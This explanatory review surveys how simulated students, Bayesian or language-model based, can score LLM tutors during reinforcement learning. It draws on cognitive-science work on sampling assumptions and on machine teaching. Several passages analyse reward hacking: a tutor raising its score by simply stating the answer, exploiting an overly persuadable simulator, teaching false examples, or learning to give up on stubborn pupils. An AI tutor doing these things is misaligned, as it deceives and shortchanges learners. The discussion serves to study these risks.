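# Simulated students as reward signals for language models that teach

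## How a simulated student becomes a reward

A language-model tutor is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to teach people rather than just answer their questions. It explains, hints, asks questions and comments on a learner's work in ordinary language. Earlier computer tutors needed experts to write every hint and feedback rule by hand. Now a single prompt can produce a fluent tutor, and Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reaches millions of students, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the field by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026).

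Language models are poor teachers by default, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons. The text that models learn from is weighted heavily towards questions followed by answers, and the later stages of training reward replies that help immediately. A good tutor often has to withhold the answer or ask a question that helps only several turns later. One remedy is to change what training rewards by showing each explanation to a simulated student, a program that stands in for a human learner, and scoring the tutor by how the student's answers or beliefs change.

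### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write a perfect explanation for the model to copy, or say why one explanation is better than another. But because the algorithm works only from the reward, it also reinforces any trick that raises the reward without improving the explanation.

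Chess is a clear example because a computer can judge a move precisely. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts each round from a position where a real player made a bad move. The tutor sees the board and writes guidance, and the simulated student reads it and chooses a move. A chess engine, Stockfish, scores the player's original move and the student's move, and the reward rises with the improvement. Two further checks, on teaching style and on errors about the board, scale the reward. The algorithm then updates the tutor but keeps the student frozen, so the tutor can't increase its reward by making the student easier to teach.

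The same guidance could earn a tutor different rewards depending on which program simulated the student. In one of Yang and colleagues' test positions, the player had pushed a pawn and missed a strong queen check. The guidance was to compare that move with "a forcing queen move that gives check from the queenside", without naming the square. Their simulator, trained on chess players' records, found the check, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model prompted to play the same student, moved the queen to the wrong square.

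Outside chess, the loop is the same, but the student usually returns a test answer or a degree of belief. The teaching model writes an explanation, the simulated student responds to it, and the response determines the reward used to update the teaching model.

### Belief gain and learning gain

Belief gain is the learner's probability for the truth after an explanation, minus that probability before it. Writing $h^*$ for the true hypothesis:

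$$\text{belief gain} = P_{\text{after}}(h^*) - P_{\text{before}}(h^*)$$

A learner who gave the truth a probability of 0.2 and now gives it 0.7 has a belief gain of 0.5.

Learning gain is a difference in test scores, post-test minus pre-test. Macina and colleagues estimate each score from sixteen attempts by the simulated student, and when the score has risen they divide the rise by the room there was for improvement:

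$$\text{normalised learning gain} = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

If the reward is a student's gain divided by the largest gain possible, a student who goes from 20% to 60% and one who goes from 80% to 90% both score 0.5. Without the division, a tutor would get little reward for teaching any student who was already fairly good.

Belief gain and learning gain can differ widely. Suppose a learner answers a two-option question by picking whichever option seems likelier. An explanation that raises the learner's probability for the right option from 0.55 to 0.95 produces a belief gain of 0.40 but no learning gain, because the learner would have picked that option anyway. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 is a belief gain of only 0.02, but it changes the answer from wrong to right, so the learning gain is the full mark. A pupil can also get better at a skill such as long division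 without changing their mind about any fact.

What the test covers matters even more. If a tutor tells a student that x equals 4, the probability the student assigns to that answer jumps to nearly one. The student then scores perfectly on the same equation but may not improve at all on a new one. An early design of this type, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), scores the share of correct answers that the simulated student gives to the tutored problem after the dialogue, alongside ratings of teaching quality from other language models. As Macina and colleagues point out, the student can still see the tutor's words when answering, so the easiest way to raise the score is to state the answer. Belief gain on a single fact has the same weakness. Even when measured accurately, either score may show only that the student was told the answer.

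Delay separates the measures again. Adak and colleagues cite delayed assessments in which immediate success and durable learning did not move together. Of the 88 tutoring studies they coded, ten measured learning in people, and one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material by their strict criterion. (Many of the 88 never set out to show human learning, so this is no failure rate.)

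### Why the student is simulated

A tutor's reward could come from real students, since they are the people it is meant to teach, but measuring its effect on them can take a lot of data. One outcome in the UK classroom trial *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) was whether pupils succeeded on the next unit of study the same day, a much better test of learning than repeating the question they had just discussed. Compared with static hints, help from LearnLM, Google's teaching model, raised success by about 10 percentage points (interval 4.6 to 15.4). Human tutors raised it by 4.6 points (interval from just below zero to 9.7). The 376 cases in the human-tutor group were too few to settle whether the tutors did better than the hints on this measure.

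Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the tutor makes. Macina and colleagues have a set of 8,671 problems and test the simulated student sixteen times after each dialogue. Even one dialogue per problem would require about 139,000 test answers, and training compares many dialogues. A human pupil couldn't supply the sixteen attempts because the first would affect the second. No one can return a pupil to their state before the lesson to try a different explanation, but a program can start again from the same text.

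Existing records don't fill the gap, because most learners leave few of them. In the collection of English learners' essays that Yang and colleagues used, the median learner wrote three essays, and more than two thirds wrote five or fewer. Gathering data of this kind typically takes months or years. Exam boards traditionally learn how hard a new question is by giving it to large groups of test-takers. In one set of US medical licensing questions described by Li, Chen and colleagues in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), more than 300 medical students answered each question. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) says its researchers used a simulated student because they couldn't get access to real students at the necessary scale. It calls future work with real students "highly important".

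Human ratings are cheaper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to finish training a chatbot, people compare replies and training favours the kind they prefer. Teachers or pupils could compare explanations in the same way. But a preference records the reader's impression of an explanation. A rater who already knows the subject may not notice the step that would lose a beginner, and a pupil who found everything clear may still fail the next problem. Adak and colleagues describe one such case, a system called Ruffle&Riley in which two language-model agents work through a teaching script. It engaged students more than reading did but gave no significant short-term advantage in learning. Rating single replies also penalises a tutor that withholds an answer to help the student work something out later.

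Ratings still provide information about accuracy and tone. Yang and colleagues used them to check their finished chess tutor, which competitive players rated above the alternatives. This is decent evidence that the guidance was sound, but ratings don't measure whether anyone who read it went on to play better chess.

### Two kinds of simulated student

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in an explicit set and updates those probabilities as it receives examples. The size of each update depends on the learner's sampling assumption, which is its assumption about how someone selected the examples. A language-model learner is another language model that reads the explanation and then replies, or answers a test, in the student's place.

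Belief gain is easy to compute with a Bayesian simulated student, because developers can read its probabilities directly. A language-model student can process an explanation in ordinary prose, but it is much harder to see how the explanation leads to the student's answer. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a method in which the model predicts the student's next remark from the conversation so far, the problem and, where available, a description of the student. Developers can only prompt the model or also train it on real students' remarks.

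### Pseudo-students before language models

Simulated students are decades older than their use as rewards for language models. VanLehn (1990), in *Two Pseudo-Students*, wanted to use them to test teaching materials. Engineers could find faults in a design by simulating it before anyone built it. Textbook writers had to finish their lessons in detail and try them on pupils at some expense, and then received only an overall score and some comments. A "pseudo-student" would learn from a draft and record how it learned, so that the writer could find exactly where the learning went wrong.

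VanLehn's main example, Sierra, learned subtraction from the worked examples and exercises in two American textbooks. He built it to make the kinds of mistakes children make. Some children learn a faulty procedure, or "bug", that leads to the same wrong answer every time they meet the same problem. When a lesson allowed more than one generalisation, Sierra copied itself to follow each one, and by the end it had learned 63 procedures. VanLehn compared the errors these produced with those of 1,147 children aged six to nine. Sierra reproduced between 52% and 85% of the children's bugs, depending on how they were counted.

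Sierra also produced usable advice. According to the simulation, many bugs arose because pupils had to attempt problems before they had mastered the method, and tests were one cause. Both textbooks spread borrowing over increasingly difficult lessons, but Sierra's traces suggested mixing simple and complex cases in the first lesson. VanLehn added that no one would trust such suggestions without careful validation against human students.

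VanLehn left language out of Sierra because he assumed that children who acquire bugs learn mostly from examples and make little use of what the book or the teacher says. That may well be right about those children, but it meant that Sierra could be used to compare two sequences of examples, not two explanations. Language models removed that limit, which is a large part of why simulated students are now a practical source of reward.

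Teacher training was the other early use. In the mid-1990s, a prototype simulated student solved physics problems on a workstation screen while a human tutor watched and gave advice at certain points. Current versions use language models to simulate a small class for novice teachers. Realistic behavior matters a lot in this use because the purpose is to give teachers practice.

In *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners*, Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues (2015) describe testing materials on simulated learners as a "crash test" for instruction, an idea they say VanLehn was perhaps the first to suggest. Their program, SimStudent, learned algebra from examples and feedback. A beginner who is shown that "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7 may conclude that one subtracts whatever number is there, and then subtract 2 from both sides of 4x − 2 = 5. SimStudent predicted such errors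 much better when it started with weak background knowledge. When it started with strong knowledge, its mistakes almost never resembled those of real pupils.

That result looks like a problem for language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge. Li and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on exam questions and found that questions hard for people were often trivial for the models, and mostly remained so when a prompt asked the models to act as weak students. A model can easily sound confused, but it is much harder to make it get the same things wrong as a struggling fourteen-year-old.

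Koedinger and colleagues also say that trusting a crash test requires a randomised experiment to check whether the lesson that was better for the simulated student is also better for human learners. None of the examples they reviewed had included that experiment.

In these older uses, a person could check the simulation's output before it affected a lesson. An author who read Sierra's trace, for example, could reject a silly suggestion. In reinforcement learning, the score updates the tutor directly and repeatedly, so training can exploit any way in which the simulated student is easier to persuade than a real one. The first question is therefore whether the simulated student changes its answers as real students do. Yang and colleagues ask for fidelity, meaning that its answers and errors match a real student's, and for responsiveness, meaning that it readily changes its answer after guidance.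 But a program that took every piece of good advice would be perfectly responsive and unlike any real pupil. The second question is what happens to a tutor when training optimises it over many rounds against a student that only partly matches people.

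## What human learners assume about how examples were chosen

The same example can justify different conclusions, depending on how the learner thinks it was produced. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) describes a hiker who reaches a fork and finds a large branch partly blocking one path. The branch is most likely random debris, which the hiker can ignore. But if a friend went ahead a few minutes ago, the friend may have put it there to signal which way to go.

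When a teacher gives pupils an example, what they should conclude depends on whether they think the teacher chose it at random or for a purpose. A simulated student that makes the wrong assumption can return the wrong belief gain.

### Bayes' rule and three likelihoods

A Bayesian learner's prior probability for a hypothesis, $P(h)$, is how likely the learner thought it before seeing the data. When data $d$ arrive, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

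$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability of getting these data if $h$ is true. The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis, so that the new probabilities total one. The learner's sampling assumption enters the formula only through the likelihood. Two learners with identical priors can therefore apply the formula correctly to the same example and still disagree if they make different sampling assumptions.

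Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) note in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that most models of learning leave out where the examples come from and in effect treat them as random.

Under weak sampling, someone picks an object at random from everything available and then says truthfully whether it belongs to the concept. Each of the $N$ objects has a $1/N$ chance of being picked, whatever the concept is, so every hypothesis that agrees with the label gets the same likelihood. Suppose a speaker has "cat" in mind, happens to point at a desk and says "no". The learner can rule out "desk" and "furniture", but has no new reason to prefer "cat" to "dog".

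Under strong sampling, the examples are random draws from the concept itself. If a hypothesis $h$ covers $|h|$ objects, the chance of drawing any one of them is $1/|h|$, and for $n$ independent draws:

$$P(d \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n} \quad \text{if every example fits } h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The size principle follows from the assumption that examples are drawn at random from the concept. Each example that fits both a 10-member hypothesis and a 100-member one multiplies the odds in favor of the smaller by 10, so three examples multiply them by 1,000. A narrow set of examples would be a strange coincidence if the broad hypothesis were true. If "dax" meant dog, for example, three randomly drawn daxes would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

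Pedagogical sampling assumes a teacher who knows the concept and wants the learner to reach it. Shafto and colleagues write the teacher's choice of an example $x$ as:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(x \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The more an example would raise the learner's belief in the true concept, the more often the teacher picks it. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors more helpful examples. At $\alpha = 1$, the value used throughout, the teacher picks examples in proportion to the belief they produce. With a very large $\alpha$ the teacher picks only the best example, and with $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random from the true ones, as in ordinary random sampling. Always picking the best example works only if the teacher knows exactly what the learner already believes and how the learner will reason.

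### The recursion, worked through

This definition is circular because the teacher's choice of examples depends on what the learner will infer, and the learner's inference depends on how the teacher chooses them.

One way to solve it is to start with a simple learner and alternate between teacher and learner. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, label the steps. $L_0$ is a learner who assumes that the examples are random, $T_1$ is a teacher who picks examples to help $L_0$, and $L_1$ is a learner who expects examples from $T_1$. The levels can continue beyond $L_1$. Shafto and colleagues continue until another round makes no difference. They add that people need not go through these steps mentally, since the equations describe only the end result of the reasoning.

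A small case shows how much the sampling assumption matters. Category A is {1, 2} and category B is {1, 2, 3, 4}. The learner thinks A and B are equally likely before someone gives 1 as an example of the correct category.

Under weak sampling, 1 is equally likely under A and B, so belief in A stays at 0.50. Under strong sampling, the chance of drawing 1 is 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B. That makes A twice as likely as B, so belief in A rises to 0.67.

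Pedagogical sampling assumes a helpful teacher who chooses examples based on what a strong-sampling learner would believe after seeing them. The last two columns come from rescaling that learner's beliefs so that the probabilities of each teacher's choices add up to one.

| Example shown | Learner's belief in A | Learner's belief in B | Chance that a teacher of A picks it | Chance that a teacher of B picks it |
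|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 |

A teacher of B would usually show 3 or 4, since either one settles the matter. A learner who expects this and sees 1 instead can put 1/2 and 1/8 into Bayes' rule:

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/8} = 0.80$$

Under strong sampling, the learner would need two random examples from {1, 2} to reach the same belief. Another round of reasoning raises belief in A to 0.86, and the next raises it to 0.89. In this case each round adds two to the odds on A, which go from 2 to 1, to 4 to 1, to 6 to 1 and so on, so belief in A approaches one without reaching it. Belief rises faster with a stricter teacher, and with $\alpha = 2$ it reaches 0.91 in the first round.

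The step from 0.67 to 0.80 is a pedagogical inference. It comes entirely from the examples the teacher did not show, so it depends on what the teacher could have shown. Suppose the teacher may also point to numbers outside the category, a case in which Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling. A teacher of A would now prefer to say that 3 is outside, and a teacher of B would prefer to say that 3 is inside. Saying that 1 is inside is an equally poor choice for both, so the learner's belief in A stays at 0.50 after any number of rounds.

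### Who picked the wugs?

In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum compared weak and strong sampling in an experiment where adults and children had to work out what a made-up word meant from three examples. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes the examples as three blue circles with lines in them, which left open whether "wug" meant any circle with lines or only a blue one. For some participants, a teacher who knew the word picked all three examples. For the others, the teacher picked one, and the participant picked two more and learned that these were also wugs.

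Both groups saw the same three blue circles. If the teacher picked them and "wug" covers every colour, it is a coincidence that all three are blue, so the size principle favours the narrow meaning. But if a participant picked two blue circles to match the first, their shared colour comes from the participant's own choice and isn't evidence about the word.

Participants settled on the narrow meaning more often when the teacher had picked the examples. The effects were very large for psychology, but they came from only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

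| Study | People analysed | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, adults | 14 | 1.49 (0.01 to 2.97) |
| Original, children | 24 | 1.21 (0.19 to 2.23) |
| Replication 1, online | 195 | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.51) |
| Replication 2, online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 (−0.22 to 0.88) |
| Replication 3, in person | 31 | 0.45 (−0.38 to 1.28) |
| Replication 4, online, with more uniform objects | 140 | 0.59 (0.15 to 1.03) |
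| Replication 5, a preregistered repeat of the fourth | 347 | 0.71 (0.43 to 0.99) |
| All seven combined | | 0.53 (0.28 to 0.78) |

The effect is real, then, but probably about a third of the size first reported for adults. Lewis and Frank warn against attributing its recovery in the last two replications to the more uniform objects, because the effect grew almost as much between the fourth and fifth replications, which used the same procedure, as between the first and second, which used different ones. They also had to exclude many people, including 79 of the 294 recruits in the first replication, whose answers fitted neither the narrow meaning nor the broad one.

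The experiment can't distinguish learners who assume strong sampling from those who assume pedagogical sampling, because both would favour the narrow meaning when the teacher picks. It shows that people care whether the person choosing knew the answer, but it doesn't show whether they also consider that person's wish to help.

### Does the size principle hold?

Xu and Tenenbaum's broader account of word learning also depends on the size principle, but the evidence here is mixed. Under their model, a learner who sees three Dalmatians should infer a narrower meaning for a word than a learner who sees one. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that this narrowing disappeared when they showed the examples one after another instead of all together. Memory may be the reason, since a learner has to remember the earlier examples to notice that they are all Dalmatians. This matters for teaching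 because lessons usually present examples in sequence.

Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues tested the model's prediction that children who know more about categories should draw narrower conclusions from several examples of the same narrow kind. In two experiments, the children with more category knowledge instead generalised more broadly.

Judgments of similarity also support the size principle. If the principle applies, a feature that two animals share, such as "has wings" or "is attracted by shiny objects", should count for more when fewer things have it, with a weight inversely proportional to the number of things that do. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) estimated these weights from people's similarity ratings and correlated them with the number of things that had each feature. The average correlation was −0.43 across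 15 categories of words, −0.63 across 17 older sets of ratings, and about −0.42 across five sets of photographs. The correlation was negative in 36 of the 37 sets.

So rarer features do count for more, although the strength of the relation varied widely from set to set and Peterson and Griffiths could not find out why. But this is limited evidence about sampling assumptions. They cite earlier work by Navarro and Perfors, who showed that the same relation can arise without random sampling if people learn features that group similar things together. A learner could therefore follow the size principle in judging similarity without considering where an example came from.

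### Teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested pedagogical sampling more directly by having people play the teacher and the learner in simple games. In the first game, the concept was a rectangle on a screen, and the teacher could mark points as inside or outside it. The most helpful pair is two inside points at opposite corners. A learner who expects the teacher to choose corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the two points, and a teacher who expects the learner to do that will choose corners.

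Eighteen of the 73 students taught before they learned. After an adjustment for area, 0.87 of their inside points fell in the corners of the rectangle, and 0.97 of their outside points fell in the band closest to its edge. Random sampling would have scattered the inside points evenly over the rectangle. Students then drew rectangles around points they believed a teacher had chosen, and they drew them so that pairs of inside points were near the corners. Students who tested two points of their own did not do this, though the comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different points.

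The second game fixed this. The concept was a set of 27 cards showing lines of different lengths, most of them close to the average. Twenty-eight people each chose three cards to teach someone else how the lengths varied, and nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one. A random draw would more often have produced three medium lines. Another 84 people then saw three cards, either chosen by a teacher or drawn at random, and rated how likely it was that new lines belonged to the set. The experimenters told half of each group the true source of the cards and told the other half the wrong source.

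People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines, whether or not one had. Strong sampling can't explain this, because it assumes only that all three cards come from the true set, which holds whether they were chosen by a teacher or at random. People who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random accepted the widest range, because they mistook lines chosen to mark the extremes for ordinary ones and so overestimated how much the lengths varied. Those who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range, because they mistook middling lines for the limits.

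The third game was about cause and effect. Turning on one of three variables might turn on the other two directly, or it might start a chain in which the first turns on the second and the second turns on the third. If a teacher turns on the first variable twice and everything comes on both times, the result fits either structure. But a teacher who wanted to show the chain would have turned on the first variable and then the second, so that the learner could see the third come on without the first. Repeating the first action therefore suggests direct causes. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the actions favoured direct causes more than students who thought the actions came from someone still trying to work out the structure, though among students who had not taught first, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.054$). When students acted as teachers,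 their choices closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 across the three structures tested.

In all three games, there were few possible concepts and the teacher had few options. Ouyang and Frank studied something closer to real teaching. They asked 40 online workers to teach a friend rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", with any examples they liked. The workers often gave a matching string and then a near miss, such as 12345 followed by 1234, and they kept related examples together. The near misses were close to the boundary of the rule, just as the outside points were close to the rectangle.

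Such examples taught other people well on the whole, but some learners read more into them than the teacher had meant. A few concluded that the five digits had to be in increasing order, presumably because they had seen 12345 and assumed the teacher had a reason for it. A pedagogical learner treats every feature of an example as a possible clue, including features the teacher never thought about.

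Good teaching examples can also look wrong to an observer. When adults speak to infants, they exaggerate some vowels but move others closer together, and some researchers had taken the second habit as evidence that this speech isn't for teaching. Eaves, Feldman and colleagues (2016), in *Infant-directed speech is consistent with teaching*, calculated which sounds would best teach a simulated infant 12 English vowels at once. The best set also moved some vowels closer together, and made most of them more variable. When they gave these sounds to other kinds of learning programs, not every kind benefited, so examples tuned to one learner's way of reasoning may do little for a learner who reasons differently.

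### What a demonstration leaves out

Pedagogical inference has a drawback. The best-known evidence comes from *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, in which Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers in a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. The toy squeaked when someone pulled out a yellow tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the viewer's face.

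The experimenter taught one group of children by saying "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and making it squeak twice. A second group had the same lesson, but the experimenter then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The remaining children saw no squeak. Every child then played alone for as long as they liked.

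The children who had the full lesson did less with the toy and found fewer of its other three functions. They also spent 68% of their time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. In a second experiment, with 64 children, the experimenter taught someone else nearby.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
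| **Experiment 1** | | |
| A full lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| A lesson that the teacher broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| A full lesson | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| A lesson to an adult | 5.31 | 1.31 |
| An adult squeaking the toy for her own pleasure | 5.13 | 1.00 |

The explanation is the same as in the example with A and B. Someone who pokes a toy at random and gets a squeak has learned nothing about the parts they didn't touch. But a helpful teacher who knew about the light and the music would have shown them, because leaving them out would make the learner less sure of the truth. So a child who trusts the teacher can conclude that there is nothing else to find. Here the conclusion was false, because the experimenter knew about all four functions and showed only one.

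The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. The children heard the same words and got the same friendly attention as in the full lesson, but the interruption removed their reason to think that the teacher had finished. This makes it hard to argue that children explored less after the full lesson just because an adult had told them how the toy worked.

The overheard lessons fit the same account. A teacher chooses examples for the person in front of her, so an onlooker can treat the lesson as complete only if that person knows roughly as much as the onlooker does. Another child probably does, but an adult may not need to be told about the music, so the teacher could leave it out. Bonawitz and colleagues could not fully rule out that the children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, though they point out that these children learned about the squeak equally well.

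A test on the squeak alone would not reveal this drawback. A pupil who is shown one way to solve a problem may likewise conclude that there are no others, and would still pass a test on that method.

Some sensitivity to how examples are chosen seems to appear much earlier, in infancy. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment where infants watched someone draw balls from a bin. An unlikely set of balls surprised the infants when the person wore a blindfold, but much less when the person could see inside and might have been choosing. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) argue in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* that infants use information about how a sample was chosen when deciding how widely a property applies.

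Learners can also revise their opinion of a teacher. Shafto and colleagues suggest treating $\alpha$ as something the learner infers from the teacher's examples. Suppose the learner in the earlier example later discovers that the category was B. A helpful teacher of B would have shown 1 with probability 1/8, while a teacher who picked at random would have shown it with probability 1/4. A learner who had thought the two kinds of teacher equally likely should now give the helpful one a probability of 1/3. The learner then has good reason to rely less on what that teacher leaves out next time, even though the teacher said nothing false.

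### How far real learners fall short

Unlike people, the model learner applies one sampling assumption consistently. In the rectangle game, students who had taught first also placed an inside point near a corner when it came with an outside point. Students who had only learned did the opposite, as if no teacher were involved. In the game about causes, one test used surprising events, in which the same action worked once and then failed. The teacher's choice of action still indicated the answer, but only students who had taught first used it. The other students' answers were no different from chance, even though they knew a teacher had chosen the actions.

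This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate pupils, because few pupils have ever taught the subject they are studying. Telling people how someone selected the evidence does not ensure that they draw every conclusion that follows from the selection. They seem to make the simpler inferences, such as expecting examples to mark the limits of a category, but to miss those that require imagining what else the teacher might have done.

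Lewis and Frank cite a 2012 study by Navarro, Dry and Lee that found large differences in how strongly people assume that examples come from the concept. A person's assumption might fall anywhere between weak and strong sampling. In the example with A and B, a learner who gives the two assumptions equal weight would put A at 0.60. If half the pupils in a class assume weak sampling and half assume strong sampling, their average would be 0.58, although no pupil holds that belief. A simulated student matched to the average could therefore be wrong about every pupil.

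Teachers vary too. About half of the people who chose line cards did not pick the short, medium and long set that the model favours. In Ouyang and Frank's study, 6.6% of the examples had the wrong label, and some people gave only one example. The best value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. Shafto and colleagues fitted their data well with a value of 1. With real people's examples of string rules, Ouyang and Frank found that assuming a helpful teacher did not improve a learner program at that value, but improved it a lot at higher ones. In one of the better cases, the program's probability for the right rule rose from 0.25 to 0.80. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be stricter than the usual model allows.

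It's also hard to find out what people assume when nobody tells them how the examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank point out that every psychology experiment is a social situation. Participants know that a researcher made the materials, and may suppose that the researcher had a reason for each one. If so, an experiment meant to measure how people learn from random examples may partly measure what they think the researcher wanted them to notice.

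## Scoring an explanation with a Bayesian learner

Real learners make different assumptions about how a teacher chose the examples. A developer who builds a Bayesian simulated student has to choose an assumption for it, and with the wrong one, the tutor can be rewarded for giving the worse of two explanations.

### The procedure

To compare several explanations, the developer goes through six steps:

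1. List the hypotheses the learner might believe, including the true one, $h^*$, and the likely mistakes.
2. Give each hypothesis a prior probability that represents what this learner thinks before the lesson.
3. Choose a sampling assumption, which determines how probable each explanation is under each hypothesis.
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out what the learner would believe after each explanation.
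5. Score each explanation by the learner's belief in the truth, minus any cost.
6. Pick the explanation with the highest score.

For an explanation $e$, which may be just one example, the score is:

$$\text{score}(e) = P(h^* \mid e) - \text{cost}(e)$$

The cost covers anything besides its effect on belief that makes an explanation worse, such as its length. It is in the same units as belief, so a cost of 0.1 means the developer would give up ten percentage points of belief to avoid it. Scoring by belief gain instead would subtract the same prior from every explanation, so the ranking would not change. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, and training replaces step 6.

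### How a wrong assumption reverses the choice

Take the categories A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 2, 3, 4} again, with equal priors, but suppose B is now the true category. The tutor can show either 1 or 3. Showing 3 raises belief in B to 1, because 3 isn't in A. Showing 1 can lower belief in B, even though 1 is a true example of B. Belief stays at 0.50 under weak sampling, but falls to 0.33 under strong sampling and 0.20 under pedagogical sampling.

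If neither example carries a penalty, 3 is the better example for every learner. But suppose showing 3 carries a penalty of 0.6, perhaps because it needs a long introduction.

| Example shown | Cost | Score, weak sampling | Score, strong sampling | Score, pedagogical sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a weak-sampling simulator, the tutor gets more reward for showing 1 than 3 (0.50 against 0.40). But a pupil who makes pedagogical inferences does better with 3 (0.40 against 0.20). The simulator therefore trains the tutor to make the wrong choice for this pupil, even though all its calculations are correct.

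The two assumptions lead to different choices at any penalty between 0.50 and 0.80, because showing 3 instead of 1 adds 0.50 to belief under weak sampling and 0.80 under pedagogical sampling. Below that range both lead to showing 3, and above it both lead to showing 1.

The opposite mistake also lowers the score. At a cost of 0.6, a pedagogical simulator would train the tutor to show 3, and a weak-sampling pupil would then score 0.40 instead of 0.50. That loss of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 lost through the first mistake. At a cost of 0.7 the two losses swap, so neither assumption is always safer to build into the simulator.

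A class may contain both kinds of pupil. With a penalty of 0.6, showing 1 gives the higher average score only if more than two thirds of the class assume weak sampling. A developer who cared most about the lowest-scoring pupil would show 3 to any mixed class, because no pupil would then score below 0.40.

All of this assumes that the tutor must show an example. Staying silent carries no penalty and leaves the pupil's belief at 0.50. For the pedagogical pupil, that is a better result than either example gives, unless that pupil also draws conclusions from silence.

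### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the study of the general version of this problem. A teacher, often a program, knows the target and chooses data that will bring a particular learner close to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the objective as:

$$\min_{D} \; \text{risk}(\hat\theta_D) + \eta \, \text{cost}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $\hat\theta_D$ is what the learner concludes from them, the risk is how far that conclusion is from the target, and $\eta$ sets how much the cost matters. For a Bayesian learner, Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, uses the negative logarithm of belief in the truth as the risk:

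$$\min_{D} \; -\log P(h^* \mid D) + \text{effort}(D)$$

The logarithm gives a doubling of belief the same value whether the belief starts at 0.01 or 0.4, so a cost chosen for one kind of score can't be reused for the other. With the cost of 0.6 from the example above, Zhu's formula favors showing 3 even under weak sampling (0.60 against 0.69, where lower is better).

A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen. Suppose a learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, to within 0.001. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about ten if the learner can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two, one on either side of the cut-off.

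But the best examples depend on the learner and may not resemble the truth. In one of Zhu's cases, three outcomes occur 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, but the learner initially expects the first to be the most common. With no penalty for using more examples, the program he used reached 3,215 and would have kept adding more, which he calls "brute-force teaching". With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best set has ten examples: none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third. A representative set of one, three and six scores worse because it does less to offset the learner's initial bias. Someone without that bias who estimated the frequencies directly from the ten examples would conclude that the first outcome never happens.

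The optimal example can even be false. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner who estimates the slope of a line through zero but pulls every estimate towards zero. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the teacher expects the learner to halve the slope in the example. The teacher then shows the point x = 1, y = 2, which isn't on the true line, so that the learner will arrive at 1. If the learner in fact divides by three, it arrives at 2/3 instead of 1.

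Zhu and colleagues note that lying to students may raise ethical questions. Lying is also a practical problem for anyone who uses the learner's belief in the truth as a reward, because that reward depends on what the learner ends up believing, not on whether the explanation was true. The developer has to limit the tutor to true explanations or penalise false ones separately.

Under this objective, some learners are too stubborn to be worth teaching, because their prior is so strong that any practical set of examples would barely move it. The best choice is then to give no examples. That may be reasonable for a robot, but if the objective were a tutor's reward, an overconfident guess about a pupil's stubbornness could train the tutor to give up on them.

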